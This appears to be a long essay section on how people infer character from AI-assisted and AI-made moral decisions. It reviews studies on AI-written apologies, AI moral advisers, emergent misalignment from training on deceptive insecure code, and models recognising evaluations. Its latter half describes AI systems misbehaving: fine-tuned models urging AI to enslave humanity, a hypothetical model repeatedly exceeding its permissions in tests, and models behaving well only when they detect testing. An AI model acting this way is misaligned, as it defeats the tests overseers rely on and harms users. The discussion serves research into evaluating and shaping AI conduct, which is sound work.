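Suppose Ana loses her neighbour's spare key and sends him an apology that AI helped her write. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) asked how such help affects how much a message reveals about its sender. In their first study, 119 people read a message from a man called John, who either apologised for a badly received event or blamed the reader for it. Some participants saw a label disclosing that AI had helped write parts of the message. All participants rated how likely a warm person and a cold person would be to communicate this way, and the researchers divided the warm-person rating by the sum of both ratings. A score of 0.5 means that the message doesn't distinguish warm people from cold ones.

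The unlabelled apology scored 0.75 and the labelled one 0.50. If we treat the ratings as probabilities, an unlabelled apology is three times as likely from a warm person as from a cold one. It could then make a neighbour who was 70 per cent sure that Ana was warm 88 per cent sure, while the labelled apology would leave him at 70 per cent. The label also raised the blame score from 0.39 to 0.50, but this difference was not statistically significant.

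In the second study, 280 people read one of four kinds of message and rated John's warmth on a seven-point scale.

| Message | Without AI label | With AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

Khadpe and colleagues conclude that using AI weakens the evidence a message provides about its sender, whether it reflects well or badly on them. The results for thanks and apologies support this. The small rises for boasts and blame were not significant, so the data are evidence against a uniform penalty for using AI but don't show that AI makes an unkind message look less cold. When the researchers asked why John had used AI, participants mostly thought he wanted help finding the right words. Only 9 of the 145 reasons they gave reflected badly on his warmth.

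*Negative Perceptions of Outsourcing to Artificial Intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) found harsher opinions in six studies with 3,935 British participants. Participants judged people most harshly for using AI for tasks that are part of a relationship, such as love letters, apologies and wedding vows, and much less harshly for using it for computer code and daily schedules. According to the University of Kent, where the researchers work, participants thought that people who used AI for personal messages were less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier.

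People can be judged less moral for using AI even when they admit it. In *Using AI for apologies could cause 'Canadian Sorry' to lose its soul*, Gonzales describes what the researchers treated as the best case, in which someone used AI only for ideas and feedback and said so. Participants still rated this person as less moral, warm and authentic when the task was a love letter, a vow or an apology. When the task was code or a recipe, they thought the person had made less effort but did not think worse of the person's character.

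The researchers attribute this to people taking effort as a sign of caring. A man indifferent to his bride is unlikely to spend three evenings on his vows, so well-written vows are good evidence that he cares. If he could have produced them in a minute, they are much weaker evidence. Collins, in *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*, mentions a newlywed who was deeply hurt to discover that her husband had used ChatGPT for his vows. *A Costly Co-Pilot*, which reports four studies with 1,219 people in three countries, also found that AI users received lower ratings for moral character.

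These findings may conflict less than they seem. If the neighbour thinks worse of Ana than of someone who wrote his own apology, he may regard her use of AI as a bad sign, or he may just have less evidence that she is sorry. To tell which, researchers would need to compare her with someone who had not apologised at all.

Most of this research is about messages, so it is only indirect evidence of what people would think if Ana let AI decide about her father. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (2025) is closer to her case because it studied how people punish selfish decisions made after advice. Participants punished selfishness less if the adviser had recommended it, and more if the adviser had recommended generosity. The punishment did not depend on whether the adviser was a person or an AI. But participants held those who followed an AI more responsible than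 those who followed a person, perhaps because a human adviser can share the blame.

### How moral advice affects the person who asks for it

Advice that leaves the decision to Ana could still influence her more than she realises. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* with 165 people in Russia. A control group judged 18 trolley-style dilemmas alone. Each of the other participants first heard answers either from people on a video call or from what seemed to be an AI. On 12 of the dilemmas, these answers went against what most people think is right. The people on the call were actors, and the "AI" was a set of recordings in a robotic voice. Some of the participants who heard the "AI" got only its answers, and others also got a sentence or two of reasoning.

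On the researchers' index, where a lower score means more conformity, participants averaged 1.56 with the unexplained AI, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons, and 1.12 with the human majority. The last two did not differ reliably. But 56 per cent of the answers people gave aloud in front of the human majority differed from what they wrote privately, compared with under 3 per cent for the AI that gave reasons. The majority seems to have affected what people were willing to say, whereas the AI's reasons may have changed their minds.

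Venerina and colleagues suggest that this kind of influence could last, but they did not test participants again later. They also did not include a human majority that gave reasons, so the reasons themselves may have persuaded people, whoever gave them.

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found instead that advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five influenced participants just as much when it came without an argument. The two results may differ because the Russian participants kept hearing answers that seemed wrong to them. In interviews, some who heard no reasons said they had concluded that the machine was badly trained. People may need reasons to accept advice only when it seems strange to them.

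These results add to a more general objection to artificial moral advisers. In 2022 Yuxin Liu, Vallor and their colleagues argued that proposals for such advisers rest on a mistaken view of moral psychology. An adviser that applies Ana's own values would need those values to be fairly settled, but people's values shift with the situation. People may also react to advice in ways its designers don't expect, such as taking it as permission to stop worrying or ignoring it when it is inconvenient.

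People may also be poor judges of their own independence. Venerina and colleagues cite earlier work in which people followed ChatGPT's moral advice but underestimated its influence on them. A participant in their own study said the AI had given him something of a hint, but felt he had made the decision entirely alone. Ana's feeling that a decision is her own is therefore weak evidence that she thought it through.

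### Keeping the decision with the person

In *Tempted to cheat*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Köbis holds users responsible for dishonest requests and developers responsible for missing safeguards, and says that interface design also matters. His results suggest that a system should require explicit instructions where someone could profit by cheating. Before filing Ana's tax return, for instance, the system could show her that her instructions will leave out £2,000 of income and ask her to confirm. The comparison between rules and the dial suggests that fewer people would then cheat, though some still would.

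People should also be able to do the task themselves, perhaps by default. After trying it both ways, 74 per cent of participants in the die-roll and tax studies said they would rather do the task themselves in future than delegate it.

One natural proposal is for AI advisers to offer moral considerations instead of verdicts. This leaves more of the decision to Ana, but a one-sided list could steer her as effectively as a verdict. A better system might first ask for her provisional view and her reasons, then present the best case against that view. She would get some practice at judging, and she could see whether the system had changed her mind. Researchers would still need to test whether people who use such a system become better at judging without it.

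On Susienka's argument, someone who decides about another person's life must do more than sign off on an AI's recommendation. A doctor who uses one should have the time and authority to reject it, and should be able to explain to the patient why she accepted it in his case.

In the lost key example, the AI could ask Ana what happened and how it affected her neighbour, then leave the writing to her. If she tells him the AI helped, he may still give her a little less credit. But she will have had to think about him standing outside his front door in the rain, and she may decide to apologise in person.

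## Designing AI systems whose decisions will be read as character

If the AI that advised Ana had said that her father would be less of a nuisance in a nursing home, she might have concluded that it was callous and ignored what it told her next. People judge AI systems by their moral decisions, as they judge one another. Designers need to know what people will infer from a system's conduct and how often those inferences will be right.

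### What people infer from an AI's moral advice

In the first of four studies in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) gave 1,008 British adults two moral dilemmas, each with an adviser's recommendation. Some participants read that the advisers were human experts and others read that they were AI systems, but the advice and the reasons for it were the same. Participants trusted the AI advisers less, were less willing to rely on them for other issues, and were more willing to blame someone who followed their advice.

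Trust also depended on what the advisers recommended. In one dilemma, people hiding from enemy soldiers can save themselves only by smothering a crying baby. Participants trusted advisers of either kind less if they recommended the killing for the greater good. They were more favourable to utilitarian advice when the death was a side effect, as when someone diverts poisonous gas from a room with several people to a room with one, but apparently because they agreed with it. Once the researchers controlled for agreement, participants had more trust in advisers who refused to sacrifice anyone, in both kinds of dilemma.

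In a second study, with 1,030 people and agreement again held constant, human advisers lost more trust than AI advisers did for recommending a killing. Participants also expected AI to give utilitarian advice and were more surprised when it didn't. The likelihood ratio may explain the smaller penalty for AI. If people think nearly every AI would recommend smothering the baby, they learn little about a particular AI from that recommendation. They learn more about a human who recommends it, because they expect fewer humans to do so.

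People who agreed with an AI's advice still expected to disagree with it more often than with a human adviser, as if its good answer might have been a fluke. This may be prejudice, but it could also be a sensible reaction to something unfamiliar. If a friend gives Ana wise advice about her father, she can guess how the friend would treat a sick colleague, because she knows which attitudes usually go together in people, and she knows much less about which go together in a machine.

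Tone can also affect what people infer about an AI's character. PsyPost's *new research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes a study in which people tended to find a warm chatbot more trustworthy when little was at stake. When the stakes were high, they attributed more moral agency to a competent-sounding chatbot, particularly if it recommended accepting harm to one person to save others. So people's distrust of utilitarian machines may depend partly on how the machines explain their decisions.

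People do not seem to think that a machine must have feelings before it can do wrong. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 Americans about 14 AI systems and 12 other things, from a rock to an adult human. They measured moral agency by asking how wrong it would be for each one to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. On a scale from 0 to 100, an adult human scored 94, a Tesla Full Self-Driving car scored 55, about the same as a chimpanzee, and a Roomba vacuum cleaner scored 23. ChatGPT scored about the same as a cat, although participants thought it no more capable of pleasure or pain than a rock.

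These ratings are closer to Semler's view of moral agency than to Sparrow's, but they may have more to do with danger than with character, since a car can kill someone and a vacuum cleaner probably can't. Cicero, a program that negotiates and deceives in the board game Diplomacy, got the highest score of any AI for planning and self-control but a fairly low one for moral agency. If participants had been looking for signs of bad character, its talent for deception might have counted for more.

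### Applying a rule and deciding what is right

People are more willing to let AI apply a moral rule than to let it decide what the rule should be. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) described companies that had appointed either an AI or a human executive to check that they were acting ethically, for example in how they treated workers. In every scenario, the company could make more money by being lax. In the first study, 259 people were slightly more willing to buy the company's shoes if an AI rather than a human did the checking (4.88 against 4.53 on a seven-point scale). In the third study, about a bank, the difference was larger (5.24 against 4.21), and participants thought the AI was less likely than the human to have ulterior motives.

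This is a reasonable inference from character evidence. An executive who approves a supplier may have found nothing wrong, or he may be thinking of his bonus. An AI gets no bonus, so that motive can't explain its approval. But the company that profits from lax checks also chooses and configures the AI, which participants may have overlooked.

The fourth study failed to confirm that the AI's advantage came from its apparent lack of ulterior motives. Nyilasy and colleagues told some of the 601 participants that the checker, human or AI, had previously put profit ahead of ethical guidelines, which should have removed the advantage if that explanation was right. Willingness to buy fell sharply for both, but the AI kept about the same small lead. The researchers point out that participants still suspected the human more, so the news had not made the two seem equally compromised.

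The fifth study asked 302 Americans whether an AI or a human would produce more ethical outcomes, on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer the human) to 100 (strongly prefer the AI). On average, they had little preference when the job was to apply existing labour standards (46.9) but favoured the human when it was to decide what the standards should be (34.5). When explaining their answers, 35 per cent of those considering the first job mentioned AI's lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18 per cent of those considering the second.

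### Whether one AI's misdeed counts against the others

If a plumber cheats Ana, she may become warier of plumbers, but she is unlikely to lose faith in people generally. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) looked for a similar effect with AI in *The AI Double Standard*. Participants read about an office assistant who deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and disrupted everyone else's work. Some were told the assistant was a chatbot, others that it was a person. Both groups thought worse of the assistant, and of other assistants of the same kind, than people who read about an ordinary day at the office. On a seven-point scale of readiness to do wrong, chatbot assistants in general were rated 3.93 after the story of misconduct and 2.74 after the ordinary day. Human assistants in general were rated 3.49 and 2.67. The effect was not significantly different,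 statistically, for chatbots and humans.

In a second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated AIs in general and humans in general. Ezal's misconduct now damaged the reputation of AIs when Ezal was an AI, but not the reputation of humanity when Ezal was a person. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, but it may partly reflect a difference in evidence. Everyone has met thousands of people, so one bad assistant barely changes their view of humanity, but most people know far fewer AIs. Different AI products may also run on the same model, in which case a fault in one is good evidence of a fault in another.

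*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* found a similar pattern for mistakes rather than misdeeds. In four experiments, people generalised from one AI's error to other AIs more than from one person's error to other people, apparently because they thought AI was inflexible and unable to learn from its errors. But people do not judge machines more harshly in every respect. Meier, Wylie and Laham found in *Who's to Blame?* that blame in driving, medical and military cases depended on whether the agent had violated a norm, not on whether it was a human or a machine. Even in the second Ezal experiment, participants judged the guilty AI itself less harshly than the guilty human.

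### How examples of conduct change a language model

If people are going to infer dispositions from an AI's decisions, it matters whether the AI has any. A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which determine how probable it makes each possible next piece of text. To fine-tune a model, developers show it requests paired with the replies they want, and a program alters the weights slightly to make those replies more probable. After thousands of examples, the model tends to reply in the same style to new requests. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own replies, and the weights change to favour those that score well.

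Training a model on examples of conduct leaves a lasting tendency to behave in certain ways, even though the model keeps no list of the examples. Researchers were surprised by how far the tendency can spread. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and his colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant, asked for help with programming, supplied code with security holes and did not mention them. When they then asked the model a selected set of questions on other subjects, about a fifth of its answers were seriously bad. For instance, it recommended dangerous things to bored users and wrote that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave no such answers. As *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) recounts, the team discovered the effect by accident, and other researchers have since produced it with different training methods and goals.

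One comparison in Betley's study is especially interesting for a theory of character. The researchers trained another copy of the model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class. This copy did not become broadly bad. Both sets of examples contained the same code, but only in the original set did supplying it amount to deceiving the user.

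Many researchers think the effect occurs because training strengthens a persona, a pattern of behaviour typical of a certain sort of character, which the model had already learned from human writing. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four models before and after bad training. The training had amplified internal features associated with sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features associated with safety and with being an assistant. When the researchers strengthened single features in normal models, up to 62 per cent of the answers became misaligned. When they adjusted the features in badly trained models, the rate of bad answers fell nearly to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains and domination.

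*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes one alternative to the persona explanation, in which a model stores many concepts in overlapping patterns, so strengthening one also strengthens its neighbours. Training a model on insecure code might then lead it to praise tyrants without anything that deserves to be called a character. But the same paper also reports evidence for the persona explanation. In one comparison, examples written in the voice of a bad character produced stronger and more widespread misconduct than examples that were merely incorrect.

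The damage is also patchy. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that it varied from question to question, and that a model's internal activity before the bad training partly predicted which answers would get worse. Doris thinks human traits are patchy as well.

### Habituation, self-perception and training

Part of this matches Aristotle's account of how character forms. The model is at first neither honest nor deceitful in how it writes code, repeated examples produce a state, and that state leads to more conduct of the same kind. The security class comparison also fits his view that the reasons for an act affect how it shapes the learner.

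In Bem's theory of self-perception, people infer what they are like from what they do, as Ana does when she concludes from returning a wallet that she is honest. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) describes a similar account of AI models, in which a model trained to insert security holes comes to behave as if the assistant were malicious in general, because a malicious assistant is the sort that would insert them. The paper also cites a finding that when researchers ask such models to assess themselves, the worse-behaved ones give themselves worse scores.

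Both comparisons fail in important ways. A model fine-tuned on written examples performs none of the acts in them. Somebody else wrote the insecure code, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to imitate it. A child whose mother makes her return a stolen sweet still returns it herself. This difference shrinks when developers train a model on its own replies. But Aristotle thought people were answerable for their vices because they could know that cheating would make them unjust and decide whether to go on. The model cannot do this, and its developers choose what it practises and when to stop.

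Self-perception also requires someone to look at her own conduct and draw a conclusion. The training program only calculates which changes in the weights would make the examples more probable. The trained model may closely match what an observer would have inferred about the author of the code, but that doesn't show that the model inferred anything about itself. The same changes may have produced both its bad conduct and its low opinion of itself, without the opinion causing the conduct.

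People also seem to react to a bad deed differently from models. In the experiments that Ferguson and colleagues reviewed, participants who had done or remembered something bad tended to make amends afterwards. Ordinary fine-tuning has no equivalent of regret, and a model trained on a bad example becomes more likely to produce others like it.

The biggest difference comes after training. Developers usually fix the weights before they release a model, so a decision it makes for a user does not change its dispositions. Giving Ana's father bad advice on Monday does not make it more callous on Tuesday, unless the developers later use the conversation in training. So the constitutive claim may be roughly true of conduct in training, but it is false of most decisions the public sees.

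Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, treats the formation of character as a design problem. In January 2026 it published a constitution, a document that describes the values and conduct it wants from Claude and is used in training. Apart from a few absolute prohibitions, Anthropic generally prefers cultivating judgment and good values to imposing rules. Part of its reasoning resembles the persona explanation. If it trained Claude always to recommend professional help when someone mentions an emotional problem, even when this was not in the person's interest, Claude might generalise from this and become the kind of thing that cares more about protecting itself than about helping.

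Anthropic also hopes that Claude will treat these values as its own, on the grounds that people's characters come from their nature and upbringing too. Gogoshin used a similar argument against those who think outside influences rule out moral agency. But in case training has left Claude with bad values that nobody has noticed, Anthropic asks it to give priority to not undermining human oversight, even over its other ethical values. The constitution is evidence of Anthropic's aims, but only tests and use can show what Claude is like.

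### When a model recognises the test

Developers test models by giving them opportunities to misbehave, such as by deceiving a user or exceeding their permissions. A model that recognises the test is like Ana when she knows that the neighbour is at his window, because she would then return the wallet even if she only wanted to seem honest.

Models can often distinguish tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and his colleagues showed models both test conversations and real ones. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human judges and 50 per cent for guessing. Also in 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned it might be in a test in about 13 per cent of its conversations with an automated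 auditor. The true rate of recognition is probably higher, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Newer models have since replaced both of these, so the figures suggest only how far the problem had gone by 2025.

The method used for Ana shows how much this matters. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer is 70 per cent sure a model is well disposed. A well-disposed model passes a test with probability 0.99, whether or not it recognises the test. A badly disposed one passes with probability 0.98 if it recognises the test and 0.30 if it does not.

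| How often the model recognises the test | Probability it is well disposed after a pass | Probability it is well disposed after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| Four times in five | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| Always | 0.70 | 0.54 |

Recognition makes a pass almost useless as evidence, but a failure remains informative unless the model recognises nearly every test. More tests help only if the model recognises each one independently of the others. If it has a 0.8 probability of recognising each of ten tests in this way, passing all ten raises the developer's confidence to 0.92. If the tests are so alike that it recognises either all or none, that confidence is only 0.76.

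Suppose a new model repeatedly does things its developer has not authorised in internal tests, and the developer shelves the release. The developer is treating the model's conduct in tests as a sign of what it would do for customers.

A defender of the model could point to the situation, as people do to excuse a friend who has behaved badly, but such excuses matter more for blame than for a decision about release. Perhaps the instructions were unclear, or the model treated the tests as exercises in which nobody could get hurt. People also behave differently when a choice is hypothetical, as they did in the experiment with the mice. But customers give unclear instructions too, and a model that oversteps whenever it thinks a situation is an exercise will sometimes overstep in a real one. The developer needs to know whether the conduct is likely to recur, and repeated failures are good evidence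 that it is. This decision doesn't require knowing whether the model has a bad character in any deep sense.

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should behave the same way whether or not it thinks anyone is testing or watching it. Developers cannot check this with a test that the model recognises as a test. They can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real tasks, and they can compare the results with the model's behaviour after release.

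### Letting AI only apply rules

Developers could avoid some of these problems by confining AI to rules that people have already agreed on. The studies by Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that the public would find this more acceptable than letting machines make moral decisions. Such a system can also apply the same rule to every case and log each decision, so an inspector can check each decision against the rule.

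This works best where the rule is clear and the temptation to bend it is strong, as with a ban on suppliers who use forced labour. It works less well where someone must judge whether the rule fits. Socrates objected to Cephalus that a just person wouldn't return a sword to a lender who has gone mad, and the same objection applies to a machine that always returns what was lent. The system therefore needs a way to pass unusual cases to a person, but recognising them takes some of the moral judgment that the design was meant to avoid. Users may also think the machine is impartial when the people who wrote its rules were not.

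### Giving AI a stable, published character

A developer could instead give a system a consistent character and publish a description of it. Users would then know what to expect, and anyone could compare the system's conduct with the description. This might reduce the suspicion that an AI's good advice is a fluke. It could also help people tell one AI from another, although Ezal had a name and its misconduct still damaged the reputation of AIs in general.

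The published character may be a performance. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that models trained to play a character could do so fluently while what they internally treated as true barely changed. Training that produced emergent misalignment caused broad changes in what models treated as true. Under a third method, Open Character Training, the larger model began to take on the character's view of the world. Two systems might therefore sound equally kind in conversation but behave differently in cases their training did not cover.

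People may also blame a more humanlike machine for wrongs that humans are responsible for. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* reports research in which people who saw an AI as having a humanlike mind blamed it more for a moral transgression and blamed the humans involved less. When participants rated each party separately, they did not blame the company less, so the effect may depend on how the question is asked. Developers can limit the risk by describing how a system will behave without suggesting that it has feelings, and by naming the people responsible for it.

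### Showing reasons and keeping a record

Observers of a single act often cannot tell why someone did it. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, point out that even a simple choice between two ways of dividing money may come from generosity, guilt, a wish to come out ahead or indifference. If an AI gave its reasons and kept a record of its decisions, observers would have more evidence. They could check whether a system that allocates hospital beds gives the same reason the same weight from one patient to the next. A long record would also show how the AI decides in varied situations, which is the kind of evidence the neighbour would need to judge Ana's honesty in general.

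However, a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its decision, just as people explain their conduct in flattering ways. An auditor can test a stated reason by changing the case. If the stated reason for refusing a patient a bed is his low chance of recovery, the auditor can change his age and keep that chance the same. If the decision changes, the stated reason was at best incomplete.

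Constantly recording a system's conduct has other drawbacks. The system is, in a sense, always being watched, which may well make it behave better. But its record is then poor evidence of what it would do unwatched, so a good record is not a reason to stop logging. Retraining may also change a model's dispositions, in which case the old record describes a model that no longer exists in quite the same form. Hospitals would also have to protect the patients whose stories the record contains.

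### Inferring a person's values from her choices

The last design would have the machine draw conclusions about the user's character instead of displaying one of its own. An early example is Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, who used answers from the Moral Machine, a website where people decide whom a driverless car should save when its brakes fail. The model assumes that each person gives a certain weight to features such as youth or being a doctor. It adds up the weights of everyone saved by swerving, subtracts the total for everyone saved by staying on course, and calls the difference *U*. Then:

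probability of choosing to swerve = 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*))

If the two totals are equal, the probability is 0.50, and if swerving is ahead by one unit, it is 0.73. The model estimates a person's weights from eight of her choices and predicts another five. Because eight choices are very little evidence, it assumes that she resembles other people in her group, such as those from her country. Its predictions became more accurate as the researchers included more people. It also identified hard cases, since people took longer over the choices with predicted probabilities closest to 0.50.

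Stanley and colleagues studied how people make such inferences about each other. Participants watched someone repeatedly choose between two divisions of money and predicted each choice. A model in which motives vary by degree matched their predictions better than any of over 15,000 models that sorted people into types. The neighbour's division of people into the honest and the opportunists is therefore probably cruder than the way he really thinks. But participants' initial guesses were partly wrong, because they expected others to mind having less than someone else more than having more, and most choosers minded having more to a greater degree.

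An AI adviser with a model of Ana's values could point out when a decision conflicted with them, without having to impose its developers' morality on her. But it would need her reasons for choosing as she did, and her choices may not reveal them. If she has put off every hard conversation with her father, the system may infer that she gives little weight to his wishes, when in fact she is afraid of upsetting him. Where it lacks evidence about her, it will assume she wants what people like her usually want. It would also hold a detailed estimate of her character, which an insurer or employer might want to buy.

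Even an accurate estimate describes the person Ana has been. If she is trying to become braver with her father, as Callard's stingy woman was trying to become generous, advice based on her past choices will pull her back towards the character she wants to leave behind. The system could show her its estimate and let her correct it. If she read that she seems to value her peace of mind above her father's wishes, she might object that this is unfair, or she might recognise that it is true and ring him.
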